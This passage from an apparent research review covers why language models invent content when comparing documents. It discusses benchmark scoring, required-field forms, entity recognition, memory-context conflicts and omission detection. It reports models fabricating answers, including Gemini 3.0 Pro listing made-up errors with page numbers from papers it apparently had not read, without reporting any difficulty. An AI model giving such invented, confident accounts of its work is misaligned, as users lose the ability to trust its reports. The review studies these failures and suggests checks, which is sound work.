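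The audit interval in an obscure report is the same sort of fact, because nothing else about the report determines it. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses k points, the expected score of a guess becomes p − k(1 − p). Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and setting k = t/(1 − t), so that guessing is better than abstaining only if p is greater than t.

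The table applies this to two guesses about the unseen report. The first, that the draft is stricter, has a 90% chance of being right, as in the earlier example. The second, the exact audit interval, has a 30% chance.

| Confidence threshold | Points lost for an error | Guess "stricter" (90%) | Guess the interval (30%) | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
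| 75% | 3 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | −6.0 | 0 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula yields 3.)

A penalty for errors quickly makes it unwise to invent the interval, but answering "stricter" stays worthwhile until the threshold reaches 90%, even though the model has not seen the report in either case. Penalizing errors therefore discourages claims that are probably false but does little about unsupported claims that are probably true. To discourage those, a test would have to check whether the supplied documents support the answer.

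Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but they suspect its grading guide may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented material. They expect adding a few tests for hallucination will not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't prove that test scoring makes models guess. Kalai and colleagues examined the tests but didn't train one model under each grading rule and compare how often they guessed. Developers want high scores, but a benchmark can influence a model in many indirect ways, and some developers may reward abstention separately.

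*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and adds a more direct explanation. After initial training, developers often adjust a model using ratings of its answers. If those ratings favor long, confident answers regardless of accuracy, the model learns to produce them. This seems likely to matter when a document is missing, because a rater who sees only a polished comparison may not check whether the model had both texts. The claim is plausible, but it also rests on argument.

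Most exam-style questions also come with everything needed to understand them. A model could learn to guess on a hard chemistry question and still ask for a missing attachment. The scoring argument can explain an invented report only if the habit of guessing spreads from difficult questions to incomplete requests. The image experiments make this plausible, since training only on valid images increased answers to invalid ones, but they didn't vary the scoring.

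Models that find facts equally well fabricate at very different rates. The scoring argument doesn't easily explain this difference either, because developers compete on many of the same tests.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is too simple for long answers. A comparison can contain nine supported claims and one invented claim, and a model can hedge or ask a question instead of answering or abstaining. They also note that access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a model searches for the report and finds nothing, guessing still scores better under right-or-wrong grading than saying that the report wasn't found.

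### Forms that require an answer

The policy researcher's question assumes that the model can consult both documents, and the results on invented names suggest that such assumptions encourage models to make things up. The format of a request can also require an answer. Much software has models fill in forms with fixed fields, and a form may have no place to write that information is missing.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), an experiment by an independent researcher, tested this by giving 13 models the same material and question with three answer formats. In one set, the models were given a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no text from any reply, and asked how people were reacting. They answered in prose, in a form that let every field be empty or say "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer in every field.

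When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 stated 98% of the time that it had no replies to judge from. When filling in a form with required fields, it invented a reaction all 40 times, for example reporting that opinion was mixed and listing three themes from replies it had never received. When the form offered "insufficient evidence" as an option, it chose that every time.

| Model | Invented in prose | Invented with an "insufficient evidence" option | Invented with required fields |
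|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The format clearly caused the difference for GPT-5.5, because nothing else changed. The evidence is weaker for the other models. All nine open-weight models invented reactions in 100% of answers with required fields, but most already did so in at least 82% of prose answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate dropped to zero because it refused to fill in the form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented reactions in almost every condition, so the form was not the original cause.

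Usman describes the open-weight models as ignoring the "insufficient evidence" option. That is a little too strong for Gemma 4 26B, which invented less when given the option than when answering in prose, but it is about right for the rest. Five of these models also answered through software that allowed only valid entries, including "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, they never chose it for the overall sentiment. They chose it 12 times, always for how controversial the post was, after inventing entries for the other fields.

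A second set replaced the posts with customer support tickets whose calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented something every time it had to fill in a form, but nothing when it answered in prose. In all 20 trials it chose a customer sentiment from a fixed list that left no room for a disclaimer. It never made up a quotation, because that field accepted any text and it could write "no quote available". The three Claude models refused to invent anything about these customers, although Sonnet had freely invented the reactions to posts. With the transcript supplied, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't simply general caution.

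Telling models not to invent data didn't reliably work when they had to fill in required fields. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when no reaction data existed. A similar instruction had cut invention in prose from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. With required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, while Phi-4 stopped inventing entirely. Each model had only ten trials in this test. The direct-answer instruction in the image study had the opposite aim, and it raised the untrained Qwen model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

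*PhantomFill* proposes adding one line to the form's definition so that each required list of choices includes "insufficient evidence". This fits the results for GPT-5.5, though the form Usman tested changed more than one line because it also allowed other kinds of field to be empty. The option had little effect on Sonnet and most of the open-weight models, so a developer would need to test whether a given model uses it.

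The experiment has other limits. One person designed it, using artificial cases in English, and a model judged the prose answers. The scoring also treated any specific reaction as an invention, although 12,400 likes are arguably some evidence that people liked the post. The untranscribed calls are a cleaner test, and GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern on them.

The policy researcher may accidentally create a required form. If she asks for a table that marks the draft as "stricter", "the same" or "laxer" than the report on each topic, the model has to give a verdict in every row. She can easily add "report not supplied" to the choices, and GPT-5.5's results suggest that some models would use it.

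### Familiar names

A model may be more likely to invent a report's contents if it recognizes the title. The evidence comes from interpretability research, which examines models' internal activity to explain what they do.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how small Gemma 2 models respond to the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found patterns of internal activity that appeared almost only with known names, and others that appeared almost only with unknown ones. The same patterns distinguished known from unknown names across all four categories.

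To test whether the patterns affected answers, the researchers strengthened or removed them while the chat version of the smallest model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model refuse nearly every question, and removing it greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

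Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they describe internal patterns associated with being unable to answer, which appear to be active by default when a user asks something. Recognizing a familiar name suppresses these patterns and lets the model answer.

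The model didn't know the name Michael Batkin. When it was asked which sport he plays, the patterns that lead it to decline stayed active, and it didn't answer. When it was asked about Michael Jordan, the patterns for a known name suppressed those patterns, and it answered "basketball". Artificially activating the "known" patterns for Batkin made the model name a sport apparently at random, once choosing chess.

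The case closest to an unread report involved research papers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he hadn't written. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. The "known" patterns were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. The model seems to have recognized Karpathy and gone on to answer even though it couldn't correctly name one of his papers.

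These interventions test the mechanism experimentally but don't capture all of it. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the patterns far more than they normally vary to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" patterns alone didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are among its successes.

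A recognition signal may also show that the model has an answer without showing that the answer is right. In the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and the same kind of intervention still worked on that wrong answer.

A model can also answer a question even when its internal activity contains information that the question is unanswerable. Another forum post, *Abstention geometry*, reports that a simple classifier using Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The classifier may rely on cues that the model doesn't use when it writes, so this doesn't prove that the model "knew" which questions were unanswerable. But it suggests that better detection alone might not produce more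 refusals.

Under the name account, if the policy researcher names a famous report that the model has seen mentioned hundreds of times but never in full, the title could suppress "I don't know" even though the model has no reliable memory of the audit rule. An obscure title would suppress it less. The draft might add to the effect because it is full of familiar material on audits, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that familiar topics work the same way as familiar names.

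Neither interpretability study tested comparisons between documents, so this remains conjecture. A fairly easy test would be to attach the same draft each time and name a famous report, an obscure one or an invented one. The test would need to use facts from the famous report that the model demonstrably can't recall. Otherwise, a correct answer from memory would look like a lucky guess.

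## How remembered text competes with supplied text

A model whose training data included a famous report can sometimes compare it correctly with a draft, even without the report attached. When the report is attached, the model has two sources for the same facts, its memory and the supplied text, and they may disagree.

### What memory adds and how it misleads

Memory helps models most with widely quoted works. But OpenAI's Astra also seems to have recalled some of the research papers it wasn't given when it judged whether questions were new.

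Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested how well six open-weight models answer from memory, using 959 multiple-choice questions about facts such as past minimum wages in US states. With no text supplied, the models averaged 47.9% correct. They chose "insufficient information" only 8.8% of the time and a wrong answer about 43% of the time. The questions cover isolated facts, so the rates for whole documents may differ.

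Memory can also be out of date. Suppose the 2024 edition of the policy researcher's report recommended an audit every two years, and the 2026 edition recommended one every twelve months. Most of the model's training data about the report concerned the 2024 edition, so it describes her draft, which also requires an audit every twelve months, as stricter than the report. The draft is stricter than the 2024 edition but only matches the 2026 one. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the real example of Argentina, who were the men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final.

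In other cases the model has memorized what people wrote about the report. If journalists shortened "annual audits for the largest developers" to "annual audits", the model may reproduce the shorter version and miss a real difference between the report and the draft.

The supplied copy may also differ from a text the model has memorized. A lawyer might ask a model how a contract differs from a standard form after the other side has changed the payment period from 30 days to 60. The model could miss the change if it has memorized "30" from many copies of the form.

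### How both sources feed one prediction

A language model writes one token at a time. It passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. Layers also contain feed-forward blocks, which researchers think store many of the facts learned in training. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the logit of a word w is

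logit(w) = u_w · (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ),

where o₁ to oₙ are the components' outputs and u_w is a list of numbers belonging to the word. Because the outputs add up, a component that copies from the context and one that recalls from training can push the same score in opposite directions.

Suppose recall raises the logit of "Warsaw" by 3 relative to "London", and copying raises the logit of "London" by 2 relative to "Warsaw". The logit of "Warsaw" is then higher by 1. The odds between two words are e raised to the difference in their logits, so "Warsaw" gets about 73% of the probability the two share. If recall contributed only 1, the logit of "Warsaw" would be lower by 1, and it would get about 27%.

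In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for the components of small, now outdated models that favor either remembered or supplied answers. Their prompts stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. They measured how far each attention head pushed the score toward the remembered answer or the one in the prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, they picked out one "memory head" and one "in-context head" from 384 heads.

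Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 reversed its effect. Across 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that used the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share that used the remembered one fell from 43% to 4%. Increasing the same head's output had a smaller effect, raising the share of remembered answers only to 50%.

This is strong evidence that the head affected answers about capitals, but it didn't control the choice between memory and context in general. The head mainly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to questions about other subjects, such as which company makes a product, answers from memory and answers from context both became less common, and invalid answers increased.

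*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) also divides attention heads into two kinds. It locates the conflict in later layers, where inconsistent information from the two kinds merges, and describes a way to favor either remembered or supplied text by removing heads.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, dispute this division of attention heads. They gave Gemma-2b a false capital city in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph that argued for it. Of the four most influential "context heads" in the single-sentence test, two had the opposite effect in the paragraph test. One head's effect on the probability of the context's answer changed from +0.13 to −0.17.

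Changes that worked individually could also interfere with each other. In the paragraph test, changing the best component raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that the same heads can serve both memory and context, depending on what earlier layers pass to them. This is evidence against the idea that each head has a fixed job, but not against the basic account that many contributions add up to one prediction.

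### What tips the balance

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment on 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used the same kind of conflict prompt for capitals and added questions about athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders and headquarters, and official languages.

Their most consistent result was that every model gave the context's answer more often when the single false sentence was replaced with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the claim. The median rise in the share of such answers was 19 percentage points. The rise ranged from 1 point in two GPT-2 models, which already followed the false sentence over 90% of the time, to 57 points in Qwen3-Base-8B, which went from 39% to 97%.

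Other changes had large effects but did not always push in the same direction.

| What changed | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Repeating the false sentence once | Every Pythia model favored the context in 85–97% of cases |
| Putting 128 tokens of unrelated biology text before the question | Context answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but fell by 39 points in Ministral-3 Base 3B |
| Replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | Remembered answers rose from 0% to 95% in Qwen3-14B |
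| Further training after the first stage | Remembered answers fell by 13 points on average in Qwen3, but rose by 21 in Ministral-3 Instruct |
| Using a larger model | Remembered answers tended to become more common, with wide variation between families |

Familiarity usually mattered too. Seventeen of the 31 models were clearly more likely to favor the remembered capital when the country's name appears often in ordinary text. The pattern was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because they trained on so much text that even rare countries were familiar.

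The effect of "Of course" is hard to reconcile with a model having a settled preference for memory or context. Qwen3-14B would appear to follow its context completely under one wording and almost ignore it under another. The policy researcher might get different answers by writing "what does the attached report recommend?" and "as everyone knows, the report recommends". This study did not test those two wordings, but the first seems safer.

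A full report may not easily override a model's memory, even though it is long and coherent. Every sentence of the passages in the experiment supported the claim in question, whereas a report may give its audit interval once, among many other intervals. That is closer to a condition in which Fouilhé and colleagues surrounded the false capital with true statements about the capitals of other countries, which generally made models less likely to use it. With about 512 tokens of such statements, Pythia-1.4B favored the context's answer in 29.6% of cases when the false sentence came at the start and in 7.8% when it came in the middle.

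Some models also appeared to favor the context only because they had no competing memory. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models recalled none of the book authors, even without conflicting context. Likewise, a model has no memory that could conflict with an attached report it has never seen, so testing it on such a report would reveal little about how it handles a famous one.

The study used raw text prompts, without the formatting that chat products add, and allowed only ten tokens for an answer. The reasoning models therefore could not work through the disagreement before answering, and current chat systems might handle it better.

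### Influence without understanding

Irrelevant text in the context can shift a model's answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They found that any token in the prompt becomes more likely in the output, even a randomly chosen word such as "Promotion" placed before a question about fruit. Such words usually start with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and including them in the prompt can make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

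False statements influenced the output more than true ones did. But related text could also help. Given the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favored "love" and "football", but when a sentence about the language of Russia came first, it favored "Spanish". A model also needs some sensitivity to surrounding text to use a document at all.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to whole sentences and 26 models. In one test, they gave each model a single sentence of context and then asked a factual question, such as which country Tokyo is in. The sentence was either true but about something else ("Paris is part of France") or false and about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France"). The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A base model has had only the first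 stage of training, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests.

| Model | No context | True sentence about another subject | False sentence about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
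| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

The middle column is clearer evidence of a fault than the larger fall from 79.4% to 22.4%. A model that reads "Tokyo is part of France" and answers "France" may be doing what a user who supplies a text wants, but a sentence about Paris gives no reason to change an answer about Tokyo, and the base Llama model still lost almost 35 points. The instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use, lost much less or nothing.

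The scoring may exaggerate some of these losses. A program checked whether each reply contained the correct answer's words. The instruction-tuned Gemma model's score fell from 80.8% to 53.2% when the context was its own earlier answer. That answer was usually right, so misleading content can't explain most of the drop. Perhaps the model often continued from its earlier answer without repeating the words the program needed to find.

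Removing attention heads gives better evidence that entrainment is real. Liu and Chu found that removing a shared set of 2–4% of heads roughly halved the effect. When the prompt contained an unrelated sentence, removing these heads improved accuracy in five of six models, while removing the same number of random heads did not produce a similar improvement.

Larger models were generally less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but the prompt raised the probability of other sentences on similar topics more than it did in smaller models. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up topic and style, while smaller ones copy words. If so, a larger model may be less likely to copy the draft's audit rule into its account of a missing report, and more likely to write a new rule that resembles it.

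Fouilhé and colleagues showed that a text can influence a model that doesn't use it correctly. When the prompt stated that a country's capital was a particular wrong city, their smallest Pythia model preferred that city in 96% of cases. When the prompt stated that the capital was *not* that city, the model still preferred it in 97%, so the city's name had a large effect and the word "not" had almost none. Pythia-12B did much better, preferring the wrong city in 51% of cases without "not" and 9% with it.

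If a model's comparison changes when a researcher attaches a document, the document has influenced it, but the model may only have picked up the document's vocabulary. Changing one fact in the document is a more informative test because the researcher knows how a correct comparison should change.

### True text about the wrong edition

Following the supplied text is also a mistake when the text describes something other than what the user asked about. Wang and colleagues built MisleadQA to separate this problem from false text. Each question has up to three short passages, which they label G, S and F. For a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, they work as follows:

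- G, the gold context, gives the correct wage for that date.
- S, the true but out-of-scope context, gives the correct wage for January 1, 2016.
- F, the false but in-scope context, gives the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015.

S and F therefore support the same wrong answer, which the researchers call the lure. They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, first with a prompt that gave no rule for using the passages. They then added a context-faithful instruction to use only passages that apply to the exact case, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable evidence is insufficient or conflicting.

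The table shows average results in percent. The rows for G alone cover all 959 questions, and the other rows cover the questions that each model had answered correctly from memory. In the small remainder of cases, the models chose other wrong options.

| Passages supplied | Prompt | Correct | Lure | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Ordinary | 98.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| G | Context-faithful | 91.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
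| S | Ordinary | 56.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 |
| S | Context-faithful | 7.0 | 15.1 | 77.9 |
| F | Ordinary | 17.9 | 75.4 | 6.4 |
| F | Context-faithful | 13.9 | 69.4 | 13.2 |
| G and S | Ordinary | 98.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| G and S | Context-faithful | 93.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| G and F | Ordinary | 77.1 | 21.0 | 1.7 |
| G and F | Context-faithful | 42.3 | 12.6 | 44.5 |

Under the ordinary prompt, S alone led models to give up a correct remembered answer for the lure in 29.3% of cases. OLMo-2-13B did so in 72.8% of cases, and the average without it is 20.6%. Adding G almost removed the effect of S. Adding G was much less effective against F, especially when F came first. Models then chose the lure in 38.1% of cases, compared with 3.9% when G came first.

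Whether choosing the lure after reading F is an error depends on the request. A false passage and a genuine update can conflict with a model's memory in the same way. A user who asks for the true minimum wage wants the model to reject F, but one who asks how an attached document differs from another wants the model to report the document as written. For the second user, the 17.9% of answers that kept to memory would be the concern.

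The context-faithful instruction halved the lure rate with S, mostly by making models abstain. Correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, as intended, because the models had no applicable passage and had been told not to rely on memory.

With G alone, accuracy unintentionally fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, even though the passage contained the answer. The models rarely abstained in these cases, so most of the lost correct answers became wrong answers. Most of the drop came from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which scored 77.9% and 81.3%, while the other four models stayed at 93% or above.

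The published counts also suggest that, for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, an instruction to rely on the text did the most harm on questions the models could not answer from memory. With G and the instruction, Qwen3-8B was still right about 95% of the time on questions it could answer from memory. On the rest, where it depended on the passage, the counts imply that it was right only about 66% of the time. The corresponding figure for Qwen3-14B is about 68%. The instruction changed several things at once, so the cause is unclear. In Mohammadi's pilot, a simpler instruction to point out gaps caused no false abstentions in Claude Haiku 4.5, so different wording may avoid the harm.

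The questions about dates most closely resemble a mix-up between editions of a report. With only a passage about the wrong date, models chose the lure for 35.9% of the minimum-wage questions and 28.0% of the questions from another source. Adding the right passage reduced both rates to below 1%. With passages about a different person or thing with the same name, the rate was 73.6%, which suggests that models could easily confuse two reports with nearly identical titles.

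Models often failed to notice the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked separately whether S applied to the question, the models correctly said it didn't in only 62.4% of cases. Even on questions where they recognized the mismatch, they chose the lure 20.3% of the time.

Each passage in MisleadQA is a single claim that states its date, place or subject. A real report may give its edition only on the cover, so a search system that fetches only page 40 will miss it. Mix-ups could therefore be more common with real documents. Models that reason before answering might catch some of them, but Wang and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models that had it. The policy researcher can reduce the risk by writing the edition and year beside each attachment and naming both in her question.

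## Errors when both documents are supplied

If the policy researcher attaches both her draft and the right edition of the report, the files contain every fact she needs. The model can still miss relevant passages in either document, fail to match those that deal with the same point, misjudge how they relate, or overlook a point that only one document covers.

### Passages from only one document

A model does not always receive the full text of an attached file. When files are long, the software may search for passages relevant to the question and give the model only those.

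*BEAR* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for questions that span several documents. The system arranges each document as a tree, with summaries on the upper levels and the original text at the bottom. A language model reads the summaries and picks promising branches, while a separate method ranks passages by similarity to the question. On comparison questions, the language model sometimes picked branches only from the document that matched the question more closely and missed the relevant text in the other.

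This could easily happen with the draft and the report. If the draft has a chapter on "outside audits" and the report has one paragraph on "independent assurance", a search for audits will favor the draft. The model then writes the comparison without using anything from the report.

Sun and colleagues don't count how often this failure occurs. They found it while examining 27 cases, nearly all involving medical documents, in which both methods had missed the evidence. They describe it as less common than picking the wrong part of the right document, often a conclusion that covers the topic but omits the details. The full system found 98% of the supporting evidence in this test, while a search limited to the bottom level of the trees found 51%. The lower figure suggests that simpler search systems may miss much of the evidence, but it doesn't show how often they return passages from only one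 side of a comparison.

Giving the model the full documents removes the need to search them, but some models handle long inputs badly. On artificial documents, Qwen3-32B scored 67% for completeness and 25% for hallucination when it received everything, compared with 92% and 6% when it received selected passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with the full documents (91% and 5%) as Qwen did with the selected passages. These inputs came to about 400,000 tokens for the Gemini models, far more than most pairs of policy documents.

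### Findings from files the model may not have read

A model may also fail to read some of the files and not mention it. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typo, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase (such as "supply chain" changed to "dolphin choir"). They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

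| Papers per request | Papers in total | Errors planted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

With eight papers per request, the model reported no difficulty and returned tables of errors such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and the supposed original wording. None of these phrases appeared in any paper. The model had apparently inferred what kind of error it was supposed to find and made up more of them.

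Parekh and colleagues present this as a collapse caused by larger batches, but their own numbers make that doubtful. The model found 15 of 21 errors (71%) in the request with seven papers, and one more paper is unlikely to reduce that rate to 3%. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that failed fetches would produce the same result. The study tested one model and ran each condition once, so it is weak evidence about how many documents a model can handle, but it is a clear example of what a model may write when it probably hasn't read the files.

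The recommended remedy doesn't depend on the cause. Each reported error is a claim that a specific phrase appears in a specific paper, so a program can search the paper for the phrase and reject the finding if it isn't there. The policy researcher can do the same by asking the model to support each difference with a quotation from each document, then searching the files for those quotations. This catches invented passages, but not real ones that the model has misread or overlooked.

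### Matching passages and judging how they relate

Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, used a benchmark called FIND to test whether models can find passages that conflict. Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 375 test documents, and the models had to list every inconsistency they could find. In one example, a sentence gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163 while a table gives it as $38,813,163. To detect the conflict, the model has to match the sentence with the right row of the table.

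The best model, gpt-5, found 64% of the planted inconsistencies. It generally did worse on sources with longer documents.

| Source | Average length in tokens | Found by gpt-5 |
|---|---|---|
| US labor statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% |
| Credit reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% |

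Lovering and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the source and the type of error, the scores of the two best models fell by about 2.6 points for every additional 10,000 tokens. This is a correlation, since they didn't vary the length of each document.

The models also found mistakes that nobody had planted. In 50 research papers about language processing, gpt-5 suggested 196 inconsistencies, and the researchers judged 136 of them to be genuine. Across the five sources in the table, about 52% of its suggestions were genuine. The graders often disagreed at first, and the experts who graded the financial documents agreed on only 59% of items before discussing them.

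Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In a separate set of 45 financial reports, analysts had already found real errors, mostly in the totals of long tables. The best models found only 7–11% of these errors. In 25 research papers with an error that the authors later corrected, models found the known error in 12.

FIND tests single documents, but finding a contradiction between a draft and a report requires similar work. The policy researcher's task is easier in that her question names the topic, whereas the models in FIND had to look for any problem. It may also be harder, because two organizations seldom use the same terms. A model must work out whether "outside audits" and "independent assurance" mean the same thing before it can compare the intervals. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* comes closer to testing how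 models compare separate texts.

In the Wikipedia study, experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time when a system retrieved possibly conflicting claims for them to review.

These results support using a model to suggest differences for a person to check, but not relying on its list to be complete. If gpt-5 reports four differences between the draft and the report, there could well be others.

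The models had the most trouble with structural errors, such as missing information or a reference to the wrong table. gpt-5 found 54% of these, compared with 68% of numerical errors and 70% of the rest. All the models in FIND date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Noticing what one text lacks

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can detect missing text when given both versions of a document. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes. Each model received the original and the shortened version and had to list exactly the missing lines. The two versions together averaged 5,000 tokens.

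The score, called F1, penalizes both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. If a model correctly lists TP missing lines, wrongly lists FP others and overlooks FN, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A perfect list of the missing lines scores 100%. Copying the whole original would catch every missing line but score badly because it would also list all the lines that aren't missing. The table shows seven of the 16 results, in percent.

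| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

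Added text was much easier to find than removed text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. But the inserted lines were out of place, so the models could have recognized them without comparing the versions.

Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy cutting removes several lines in a row, which a model can copy out as a block, while isolated gaps interrupt the copying. The scoring could also explain part of this pattern. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists five others. With 50 lines missing, it scores 84%, but with five missing it scores only 57%, because its five mistakes outnumber its four correct answers. The pattern still matters to someone comparing two editions of a report, since a new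 edition may drop only one or two provisions.

Their main explanation is that a deleted line leaves nothing in the shortened version for attention heads to match. A head compares a query from the current token with a "key" for each earlier token and takes information from the tokens whose keys match. The deleted line has keys in the original but none in the shortened version, so to detect the deletion the model has to search the shortened version for a counterpart and find none.

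To test this, the researchers put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had removed something. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also makes the task easier by showing where the omissions are. Fu and colleagues call the result initial evidence.

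These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are probably out of date. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar pattern in a related task, where models check clinical notes for errors. When a panel reviewed possible errors, 32.2% of suspected wrong doses survived, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions did. The paper's explanation is that a checker can quote a wrong dose but has nothing to quote for an omission. Marking the omissions isn't a practical solution, because anyone who knew where to put the markers would already have the answer.

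An ordinary file-comparison program quickly and reliably finds lines deleted between two versions of the same text. It is little use for comparing the draft with the report, because they share hardly any sentences. For that comparison, the model has to detect that a whole subject is missing, which AbsenceBench doesn't test.

### When silence supports a "no"

A model needs the whole report to support the claim that "the report does not address whistleblowers", because a single sentence about them anywhere in it would make the claim false. If the model received only five passages, it can only say that those passages don't mention whistleblowers.

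Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models observe this distinction. Call the material the question asks about S(q) and the material the evidence covers S(E). If the evidence contains no sign of the thing in question, the answer "no" is justified only when the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E),

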